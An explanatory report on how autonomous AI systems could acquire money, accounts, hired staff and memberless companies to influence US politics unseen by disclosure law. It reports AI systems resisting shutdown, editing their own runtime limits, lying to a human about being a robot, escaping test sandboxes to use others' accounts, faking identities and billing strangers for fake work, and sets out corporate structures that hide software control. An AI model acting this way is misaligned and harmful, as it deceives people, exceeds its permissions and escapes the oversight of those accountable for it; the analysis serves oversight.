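# How autonomous AI systems could gain political influence without being detected

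## What disclosure law covers and where an AI system fits

Companies, unions, nonprofits and individuals in the United States spend money to influence elections, and many of them also pay lobbyists to influence officials. Both activities are legal, but federal rules known as disclosure law require many of the spenders to report who they are, what they spend and where the money comes from. Congress wrote these rules for people and the organisations they run. An autonomous AI system pursues goals over many steps, using tools, accounts or money, without a person approving each step. If such a system came to choose where political money went, the public record might show no sign of it.

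### The four kinds of record

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the civil regulator of federal campaign finance, collects reports from candidates' committees, parties and political action committees, including super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they work independently of candidates. A candidate's committee must itemise contributions from anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, and the FEC's *Individual contributions* instructions call for the donor's name, address, employer and occupation, with the date and amount. Spenders that are not political committees must also file above certain thresholds, which the FEC's *Other filers* guidance sets at $250 per election for independent ads that expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate, and $10,000 a year for "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a candidate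 shortly before an election. Anyone can read the reports and search the FEC's *Individual Contributions* database by donor, employer, place, date or amount.

Most tax-exempt organisations file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The public can read the return, including the names of the group's officers, but generally not the names of its donors. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* lists two exceptions: private foundations and political organisations covered by section 527 of the tax code. According to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020), final regulations from May 2020 allow a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an advocacy group that may do some election work, to report donation amounts to the IRS without donors' names. The nonprofit must still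 keep the names in its own files and produce them if the IRS examines it.

The IRS (2020) said the change would have no effect on transparency. That is true for the public, which could not see those names before, but the IRS can no longer notice the same large donor behind several groups just by comparing their returns. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the IRS justified the change by saying that it did not need the names for its work, that redacting them took up staff time, and that holding them risked an accidental release.

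The United States has two lobbying registers, both online and open to all. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a lobbying firm registers each client from which it expects more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists registers if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Their quarterly reports list the client, the individual lobbyists, the issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the income or expenses, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States for foreign governments, parties, companies or individuals. They register with the Justice Department, name the foreign principal, and report their activities and payments.

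Company ownership is the weakest of the four. People form a company by filing papers with a state, and in most states the papers must name an agent who accepts legal documents but need not name the owners. In 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which created a federal register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Only government agencies and some banks may consult it. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register now covers only foreign companies that sign up to do business there.

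### Why the law requires names

The constitutional basis for election disclosure comes from the same Supreme Court decision that freed corporations to spend on elections. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to advertise it and offer it through cable television in early 2008. It challenged the ban on corporate election spending and the rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves in their ads and report certain contributors. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. It upheld the disclosure rules by eight to one, with Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting on that part, according to the syllabus in Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010).

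Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion applied exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show a "substantial relation" between a disclosure requirement and a sufficiently important public interest, in this case voters' need for information. Kennedy wrote that disclosure burdens speech less than a ban because it doesn't limit spending or stop anyone from speaking, and that it lets the electorate "make informed decisions and give proper weight to different speakers and messages". Citizens United had objected that its short ads merely promoted a film, and that a list of funders would not help anyone vote. The Court answered that voters are entitled to know who is behind a message about a candidate shortly before an election, even if the message only promotes a film, and that this interest alone was enough to justify disclosure. For lobbying, Kennedy cited *United States v. Harriss*, a 1954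 ruling that upheld registration for paid lobbyists even though Congress could not ban lobbying.

Thomas thought anonymity deserved more protection. He argued that donors who fear retaliation may not give at all, and cited the treatment of people who had supported a ballot initiative in California. The majority allowed an exception to disclosure for groups that show a "reasonable probability" that their contributors will face threats, harassment or reprisals. Citizens United could not show this because it had disclosed its donors for years without incident.

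The ruling did not change the ban on direct corporate contributions to candidates, as the FEC notes in its summary of the case. For independent spending, it left disclosure as the main safeguard. Kennedy expected disclosure to let shareholders see whether their company's political spending served its profits, and to let citizens see whether an official was in the pocket of particular interests. Both checks need people who can be held to account. His reasoning fits a company whose shareholders can sack the board, but it fits badly when no human makes or reviews the company's decisions, even if every form the company files is accurate. No party raised that possibility in 2010, and the opinion does not address it.

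### A tool, an adviser, or the one in control

AI can enter political spending in three quite different ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

In the most familiar case, a person uses AI as a tool. In the 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th congressional district, the two biggest-spending outside groups both ran ads with AI-generated imagery, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry, 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that favours stricter campaign finance rules. One ad showed the incumbent, Thomas Massie, holding hands with Democratic congresswomen; the other showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, fleeing a battlefield. People chose the candidates, raised the money, approved the ads and used AI to make the images.

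AI-directed resources are money, accounts or companies that a person or firm formally controls but uses on an AI system's advice. Suppose a company's public affairs department asks an AI system which members of Congress to support, how much to give and through which groups. An executive approves the list, though she could reject it. The law treats the payments as the company's own, and so would most observers.

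Resources are AI-controlled when an AI system decides how to use money, accounts or companies to serve its goals, and no person overrules it in practice. This is true even if a person's name is on the bank account or incorporation papers, as long as that person never decides how the resources are used.

Whether resources are AI-directed or AI-controlled depends on what happens in practice, which can change while the paperwork stays the same. An executive who has approved all of an AI system's recommendations for two years may have stopped exercising judgement, or may have received good advice. To tell which, an investigator would want to know whether she ever rejected a recommendation and whether the rejection held. That evidence is in internal messages, approval records and software logs, which are not included in public filings.

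### Hidden money and hidden decisions

People seeking political influence can conceal where their money came from and who decided how to use it. Campaign finance reporters mostly investigate the source. Petry notes that the pro-Massie group in the Kentucky race timed its activity so that its donors stayed unknown until after the primary. Dark money is election spending by groups that do not have to reveal their donors and do not. The people who decide how such a group spends its money may still be publicly known, since Form 990 lists the group's officers.

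An AI system could produce the reverse, where the source is public but the decision-maker is hidden. A company might report a large gift to a super PAC under its own name, with the correct date and amount, when an AI system had chosen both the super PAC and the amount. The filing would contain no false statement. The FEC's itemised entry for a contribution has fields for the donor's name, address, employer and occupation, but none for who chose the recipient. The treasurer who signs a committee's report vouches for the figures but cannot vouch for how each donor decided.

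Some disclosure rules depend on who is in control as well as who pays. The U.S. House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) tells registrants to name any affiliated organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it. Choosing the lobbyists or designing the strategy counts as active participation, but merely paying dues does not. Whether FARA applies depends on whether someone acts under the direction or control of a foreign principal. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, anyone who exercises "substantial control" over a company is a beneficial owner, even without owning a share of it.

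However, all of these rules apply to people or organisations. The House guidance defines a lobbyist as an "individual", and its definition of "person or entity" lists corporations, foundations, associations, unions, partnerships and governments, but nothing that would cover software. If an AI system designed a company's lobbying strategy, the disclosure report would name the company, not the system. The developer that supplied the system would not normally appear either, because it receives money from the company rather than contributing to the lobbying.

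Disclosure records have no place for an AI system as such, so it can act only under the name of a person or organization. Investigators usually trace political money by following payments back to a person, and they can do this successfully without discovering the AI system. This may not matter much when the resources are AI-directed, because the person they find had the power to say no and is answerable for the result. When the resources are AI-controlled, the person they find did not make the decision and may not be able to explain it.

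### Where the worry came from

Since the mid-2010s, some legal scholars have argued that existing company statutes might let software run a company with no human in control. They were interested in what the law of organisations permits, and politics was one of many possible uses.

AI safety researchers came to the subject through the behaviour of AI systems. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the standard argument. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build AI systems that carry out long plans, but they cannot yet reliably control which goals those systems end up with. Avoiding shutdown, resisting changes to the goal and acquiring resources all help with almost any long-term goal. Money is one such resource. Influence over the officials who regulate AI would be another, though this is an inference that the page's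 examples do not demonstrate. Those examples come from tests and research settings. In one, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down. In another, a system built to do scientific research tried to edit the code that limited its running time. 80,000 Hours calls the evidence "far from definitive" and also discusses the objection that advanced AI might remain a tool with no goals of its own.

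*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to political influence that does not require "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". In its account, governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, consumers and officials. Competition pushes firms to hand more decisions to AI systems, including investment decisions, because a firm that insists on close human review falls behind. Economic power then brings political influence, as it long has. The paper's historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. The paper adds that companies building AI already have an incentive to oppose some regulation of it for the sake of future profits.

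The tobacco case is reasonable evidence for the link between money and policy. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because tobacco executives were human, and lawsuits and legislation could eventually reach them. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that human control would fade is a forecast. A power-seeking system would have reason to hide, so investigators would look for AI-controlled resources behind false or empty names. Gradual disempowerment would instead run mostly through AI-directed resources in ordinary companies, with lawful payments and correct filings. The only thing hidden might be how little the people in charge were still deciding.

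### What has happened so far

There is no publicly documented case of an AI system secretly funding a campaign or lobbying on its own behalf. Campaign finance records do show spending by AI companies. Petry reports that in a 2026 Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, a super PAC called Think Big, which he describes as funded by OpenAI, spent more than $2 million against the candidate Alex Bores, while groups with money from Anthropic defended him. The ads discussed immigration, health care and other subjects, but not AI. This is familiar corporate politics, and nothing in it suggests that the companies' models chose the race.

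The lack of a known case is some evidence that AI-controlled resources have not been used for political influence, because an operation that moved significant sums would need bank accounts, contracts and people, any of which might have exposed it. It is almost no evidence about AI-directed resources, because a company that already took an AI system's advice on its political giving would file the same forms as one that did not.

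The nearest precedent for this kind of deception comes from outside politics. 80,000 Hours recounts that in early 2023, an AI system that could not solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle websites use to block bots, asked a worker on the hiring site Taskrabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the system claimed to have a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

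## How an AI system could get money and hire people

Political influence costs money and usually requires a person to sign a form, open an account or attend a meeting. An autonomous AI system, which developers usually call an agent, could in principle earn money, receive it as a gift, spend a budget from its owner, or use someone else's accounts. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers each of these methods, and much of it comes from experiments with real money.

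### Earning money from online work

Freelance work looks like the easiest honest way for an AI system to earn money, because a client sends a brief, gets files back and may never meet the worker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measured how much of this work AI agents could do, using 240 projects that human professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and audio. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours. Each agent received the original brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

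In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or about 1.2%, so Manus mostly succeeded on the cheaper ones.

That result is badly out of date. A table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the November 2026 model a score of 41.3% at high effort. It lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 replaced.

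Nobody paid these agents, though, and the dollar figures in the index are what humans charged for the same projects. The index also excludes work that requires talking to the client or joining a team, and an agent taking the test never has to find a customer, agree a price or collect a payment. A score of 41.3% means an agent could do a good share of freelance jobs if someone else found the customers and handled the money.

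Finding customers has turned out to be much harder. For its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs, a company that specialises in letting AI agents run businesses, had three of the strongest models invent businesses and try to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, so the agents relied on advertising. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, before counting the cost of running the models.

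Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Its top product by revenue was same-day printed funeral programmes, which brought in $338 from two orders, but that business still lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing.

These results look odd next to those from the simulated version of the same task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of $15,514.70 in the bank. But the simulation comes with customers, while real customers have to find the website, trust it and want what it sells. Three days is a short time for any new business to attract them, including one with a human owner.

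Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a looser test, in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. The company spent around $2,800 running the models, or roughly $130 per agent per day, even though most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time. Andon Labs' businesses took in an average of $55 each over a slightly longer period. The two tests used different models and rules, so the comparison is rough, but an agent earning at that rate would fall far short of covering its running costs. Those costs are falling, though, and Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1.

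### Gifts and trading in cryptocurrency

The best-known AI account to receive money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set up on X in 2024. That July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after they exchanged posts. In October an anonymous user created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, Truth Terminal promoted it, and people sent some of the tokens to a wallet associated with the chatbot. The coin's total market value peaked at more than $1 billion, and the tokens in the wallet were worth more than $1 million on paper.

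Truth Terminal was less independent than headlines calling it the first AI millionaire suggested. Ayrey had access to the wallet and vetted the chatbot's posts before they went out, so its funds were at most AI-directed. The gifts also depended on its fame. Andreessen and the token holders gave because they knew it was an AI and found it funny or thought it might make them money. A system trying to stay hidden could not raise money this way.

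An AI system can trade without an audience, but it needs starting capital, which it may lose. In October 2025 a company called Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Two models made a profit, the better one gaining about 22%, and the other four lost roughly 30% to 60%. Six accounts over two weeks are too small a sample to separate skill from luck, and all six models have since been replaced. The experiment does show that an agent can place trades for weeks without a person approving each one, once a person has opened and funded the account.

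### A budget from an owner

Most of the money AI agents handle comes from someone who chose to let them spend it. The largest budget in these experiments belongs to Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Its founders put an agent called Luna in charge and gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In its first two weeks, Luna hired staff, made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need.

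Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives the fullest account of how much help such an agent needs. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run small shops in Anthropic's offices. The first attempt lost money. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better software for tracking stock and customers, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. After these changes, the shops rarely had a losing week.

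The sums were small. Anthropic had set up an AI "chief executive" to supervise Claudius, and in one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and misstated the remaining gap by about $64.

People did a lot of the work. Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that a human would check every purchase, and staff delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. Claudius and its AI chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that a member of staff had been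 elected to the job, and the people running the project had to take back control.

Campaign finance law has many prohibitions as obscure as the one on onion futures, and an agent choosing political payments on its own could break one without intending to deceive anyone. An agent that believes an employee's unsupported claim about a vote might also believe a fundraiser's unsupported claim about what a donation would achieve.

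Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar split of work at seven vending machines, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers and could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and restocking. Claudius's shops were only AI-directed, because a person could refuse any purchase. Luna is closer to real control. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", although the company still owns the money and could presumably take it back.

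A company could use much the same arrangement for political advertising as for a shop, by putting money in an account and letting an agent spend it. Even $1,000, the amount each of Andon Labs' 15 businesses started with, would require a report in the company's name if it were all spent on independent ads in one election.

### How agents pay and who opens the account

At present, a person or company nearly always sets up an agent's means of payment. For the 24-hour trial in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent received a checking account with $250, a virtual Visa card with $100, an email address and a working iPhone app to promote. It ended the day with $250.50, five more users and no new revenue. Andon Labs gave each of the 15 businesses in its December test a US bank account, a debit card and a Stripe account for processing online payments. To the bank, payments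 from accounts like these look like any other payments by its customer.

Technology companies have also written standards for purchases by software, which differ in how easily a purchase can be traced to a person. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. A user digitally signs a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy and within what limits. A merchant or card issuer can check afterwards who authorised the purchase, and the signature should lead an investigator back to a person. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had launched a simpler standard, x402, a few months earlier. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, usually in tokens pegged to the dollar, and the site delivers the data or service. An investigator would find the wallet's address on a public ledger, but no name.

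A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet by itself, because nobody checks who is creating it. US banks, however, must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity, usually against documents or records held by other firms. A company can hold the account, but the bank generally has to identify a person who runs it and anyone who owns at least 25% of it.

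An AI system has no date of birth or identification number, so it cannot truthfully complete the application without a human signatory. Cryptocurrency exchanges must also verify the identities of their American customers. An agent that holds cryptocurrency can spend it with sellers who accept it, but would normally need to use a person's identity to exchange it for dollars.

Ordinary websites are less strict, and models differ in what they will do to get past a sign-up form. Faisal reports that in Andon Labs' December test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates. Fable 5.2 refused to do this, calling it "a false statement about identity". GPT-6.2 Astra would not even accept terms of service on behalf of a business, and it filed 21 requests for human help in three days.

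A bank would probably have rejected Neon's invented dates, because banks compare what an applicant enters with other records. But these checks establish who the customer is, and are much weaker evidence of who will decide how to use the account. A real person could pass them honestly, open an account, and then leave an agent to run it.

### Using other people's accounts

An agent that cannot open an account might misuse someone else's. The clearest evidence that agents will do this comes from security tests that went wrong in 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Along the way, they used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services. They relayed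 traffic through one and stored data in another. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. They mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had detected anything.

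The most direct evidence about money comes from one of those runs, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a piece of malicious software. To do so it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Although the model could break into a company's systems, it failed in several attempts to get the money for a phone number. It eventually found a free email provider that did not ask for one.

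*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, August 2026) describes further cases that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed, including one in which an agent faked identities to plant malicious software.

These incidents are good evidence that agents can get past technical barriers and use accounts without permission when it helps with a task, and that the victims may not notice. They are much weaker evidence that an agent could operate independently. The models were working on tests that people had set, on computers their developers controlled. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal or trying to copy itself elsewhere, but it was judging its own product, and when it published it was still arranging an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Either way, lasting independence would require much more than these models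 did. An independent system would have to find computing power, keep paying for it and avoid discovery for months, and neither company reported that its models had obtained any money.

Agents have also tried something close to fraud, with no more success. In Bottleneck Labs' test of seven models, email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, for sending too many messages. It switched to sending invoices through Stripe and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on the forum Hacker News and sent so much spam that one recipient started a public thread to complain. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. An agent like this would be easy to notice, but the test provides little evidence about whether a more careful one would be.

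### Hiring people

AI systems already seem able to recruit people. According to Fortune, when an Andon Labs café needed a barista, the lead agent posted job listings, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers on its own. Luna, an AI store manager, hired two full-time workers for a San Francisco shop and later dismissed an employee. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote until reminded.

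The legal employer in San Francisco is Andon Labs, which guarantees the workers' pay. An employer has to report wages and withhold tax under a legal name, which could help someone trace an operation of this kind. Agents also do not reliably recognize the limits of their own authority. After an employee at Anthropic's office reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee had to explain that Claudius had no power to employ anyone.

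Casual work involves less paperwork. RentAHuman.ai, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and pay them for errands such as collecting a parcel or attending an event. Within days it was advertising tens of thousands of people for hire, but that figure counts everyone who created a profile, whether or not they found work. When Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services that month, he earned nothing, and the tasks he came across were largely publicity for AI startups. A human marketing team may be behind a job even if an agent posts it. The site is therefore only weak evidence that software with its own goals is hiring people, though it is reasonable evidence that people will take instructions from software for money.

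Earlier AI systems could already get small favours from strangers, as when a Taskrabbit worker solved a CAPTCHA for one. Hiring people for political work is harder, because a lobbyist's name goes into public filings, and a campaign consultant will usually want a contract and a client who takes phone calls. Everyone an AI agent hires could also become a witness and show an investigator their messages and payment records, even if they never knew they were working for software.

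### What is realistic now

AI-directed political spending is feasible today at any size, because the AI system's owner supplies the money, the bank account and the legal name, and the system only has to choose where the money goes. A company that could afford to spend $2 million, as Think Big did in a single New York primary, could ask an AI system where to spend it.

An AI system can control spending on a smaller scale when an owner gives it a budget and stops supervising how it is spent. Budgets in public experiments range from a few hundred dollars to Luna's $100,000. Larger budgets are possible, depending on how much an owner is willing to risk on an agent that may order far too much stock.

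There is no good evidence yet of a self-funded AI system, meaning one that earns or takes its own money, pays for its own computing and has no human owner. Of the obstacles, limited earning power looks likeliest to change soon, given that Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of the same model. An agent with a higher score would still have no date of birth to give a bank, so it would need a person, or a company with a person behind it, to open an account.

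## Companies run by software with no human in control

An AI agent has no date of birth to give a bank, but a company can open an account without one. A company can also own property, sign contracts, hire people and go to court in its own name, and since *Citizens United* it can spend unlimited amounts on independent election ads. Lawyers call anything with these capacities a legal person, a term that covers even very small companies and implies nothing about consciousness or moral worth.

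An algorithmic entity is a company or other legal entity that software controls, with no human in charge. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, points out that the software can exercise the entity's rights, which in the United States include rights to privacy, free speech and spending on political campaigns. No legislature would first have to recognise AI as a person, because the software would be using the entity's legal personhood.

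### The company with no members

In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first published the legal argument that such companies are already possible. It concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a common and very flexible kind of American company. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company is run.

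*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps for creating a company run by software. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides, then transfers the software and the machines it runs on to the company. Finally, the founder withdraws. The company then has no members, but its operating agreement still gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The software can be simple, such as a program that brokers online storage, and a court would need only some way to verify what the program had decided.

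Most lawyers would accept the early steps. The dispute is over whether the company survives the founder's departure, and here Bayern relies on the wording of state statutes. Many of them follow a 2006 model law, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under section 701, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But this limit is a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement does not replace it. On Bayern's reading, a founder can therefore write an agreement that lets the company continue without members for much longer.

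Other provisions also allow LLCs without members. The model act lets people form an LLC before it has any members, so that lawyers can keep "shelf" companies ready for later use. Virginia's statute does the same and sets no default deadline for finding a member, and North Carolina removed a requirement for "one or more initial members" from its law. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from a business that software runs indefinitely. The provisions are good evidence that an LLC can exist without members, but much weaker evidence that any legislature meant to allow one that never acquires an owner.

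Bayern's argument has to hold in only one state, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance. A memberless LLC that was valid in Virginia should therefore be able to do business in Ohio.

### Two companies that own each other

Bayern offers a variant in case a court insists that every LLC must have a member. The founder forms two LLCs, gives each an operating agreement that defers to software, makes each company the only remaining member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company then has an owner on paper, but no person owns either. Corporate law has long restricted arrangements like this. Delaware's corporation statute, for example, stops a corporation from voting its own shares through another company it controls. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and Bayern's arrangement would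 not depend on a vote anyway.

A third version keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty have accepted a small payment to always vote no. He adds that a simpler arrangement would also work, in which four people who liked the idea required their unanimous consent before anyone interfered with the software.

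This last version would be the hardest to recognise from outside. The ownership records would correctly name real people, and an investigator who obtained them might reasonably conclude that those people were in charge. Only the operating agreement would show that they were not, and LLCs do not generally have to file theirs with the state.

### What a court might do

Bayern's main critic has been the lawyer Matthew Scherer. One of his objections is that an LLC stops being an LLC when it loses its last member, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lists circumstances in which an LLC with no members does not dissolve.

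He also argues that software could keep using a company after it is dissolved. A dissolved company goes through a winding-up period, which can last years. During that time it can still sell assets and bring lawsuits, and people who are not members may run the process. This would help software hold on to property, but it would help much less with political influence, because a company in winding-up exists to settle its affairs, and a gift to a super PAC would be difficult to defend as part of that.

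Scherer's broader objection is that courts would find the whole result absurd, even if the statutes permit it. Bayern responds with a hypothetical case in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who the owner is and sue. Bayern argues that returning the house would give the seller a windfall, and that the neighbours have suffered no obvious wrong. He adds that lawyers were once suspicious of companies with a single owner too.

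The robot homeowner example is persuasive about neighbours, who would have difficulty showing a legal interest in the case, but it favours the argument. A state attorney general would not have that difficulty, and Bayern accepts that a state could still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company. If an ownerless LLC had spent heavily on elections, a judge would also have a public harm to weigh, which is absent from the homeowner example. No court appears to have ruled on an LLC of this kind.

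The more practical objection is that a human must still sign documents. Bayern's method starts with a human founder who files the papers. The company can then appoint agents, and he suggests it could keep a lawyer on retainer with power only to respond to lawsuits. The lawyer would sign documents without controlling the company. But Bayern's essay is about company statutes, and a memberless LLC could not truthfully give a bank the name of an individual who runs it unless it had hired someone to do so. The objection does not defeat the legal theory, but at least one identifiable person would probably know something about the company.

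Bayern ends by arguing that nobody could reliably prevent these companies even if courts rejected them, because outsiders rarely see operating agreements and a promoter could name a false member. This argument is about enforcement and does not show that the companies would be lawful. An investigator can also check the name.

### Why LoPucki expects crime to come first

LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts Bayern's reading of the statutes but is far more pessimistic about its consequences. He expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activity, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies with human controllers. Software can't be imprisoned as a human criminal can, and it can copy itself so that it survives if one copy is caught. These traits would help little in a lawful business. The company gives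 the software an identity, which lets it deal with customers and contractors who don't know they are dealing with software.

LoPucki's reasoning also applies to campaign finance offences, although he does not extend it to them himself. The ban on straw donors, who give another person's money under their own names, works partly because donors and organisers fear prosecution. An algorithmic entity that arranged such gifts would not fear prosecution, although the straw donors would.

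His account of where the money would come from now looks too optimistic. In 2018 he suggested that researchers might already have worked out how software could earn an income, since it could beat the best human players at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and most commentators thought similar software could run a profitable business. Much more capable models still lost money overall in Andon Labs' 2026 test. The comparative advantage he describes may be real, but only a system that can support itself would have it. Such an entity is also somewhat easier to punish than he suggests, because a court cannot jail software but can freeze its bank account.

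LoPucki's more durable argument is that governments would struggle to respond. A business can register in one state and operate in another, and states earn fees from registrations, so they compete for them. Legal scholars call this charter competition. If one state demanded proof that a human controlled every company on its register, companies that disliked the rule could move their registration elsewhere, often quickly and cheaply. The state would lose their fees while stopping very little. LoPucki thinks this competition leads to "no meaningful regulation at all". He adds that most states sell companies without asking who controls them, so they could not identify the algorithmic ones even if they tried.

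The sums are large enough to make the incentive believable. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, reports that taxes and fees on companies legally based in Delaware bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue.

Still, LoPucki's claim that regulating algorithmic control is "virtually impossible" for any government goes too far for the United States. Congress can make a rule for all 50 states at once, as it did for ownership reporting in 2021. The Treasury later exempted domestic companies, which suggests that keeping a national rule in force may be harder than passing one. A national rule also wouldn't apply to foreign registries, and LoPucki argues that algorithms can lawfully control most types of entity in most countries.

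### Laws for blockchain organisations

Some states already provide for software in company law, though for a different kind of organisation, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Members of a DAO usually hold digital tokens, vote with them online, and rely on programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger, to carry out the results. Vermont's statute, which Bayern cites as a sign of where policy is heading, created a type of LLC that may provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Wyoming passed a law for DAOs in 2021, and Tennessee and Utah followed.

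DAO members had a practical reason to want these laws. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case, a federal court in California found that a DAO without a recognised legal form could count as a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has used the case to argue for new company types.

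A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) normally lets many people share control, and its programs mostly apply rules those people chose, so it is a poor model for an AI system pursuing its own goals. Some DAO laws also require at least one human legal representative. But DAO laws do show that a state can accept a company in which no individual makes the daily decisions. An AI agent could also cast a token holder's vote as easily as a person could, since a ledger shows only which wallet voted.

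### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is considering something closer to what LoPucki feared, though under supervision. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent manages "without routine human supervision or intervention". Each AIC would have one owner, called its member, who provides the capital and has the right to its profits. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a 30-month trial in which a committee of officials, lawyers and technologists decides who may take part.

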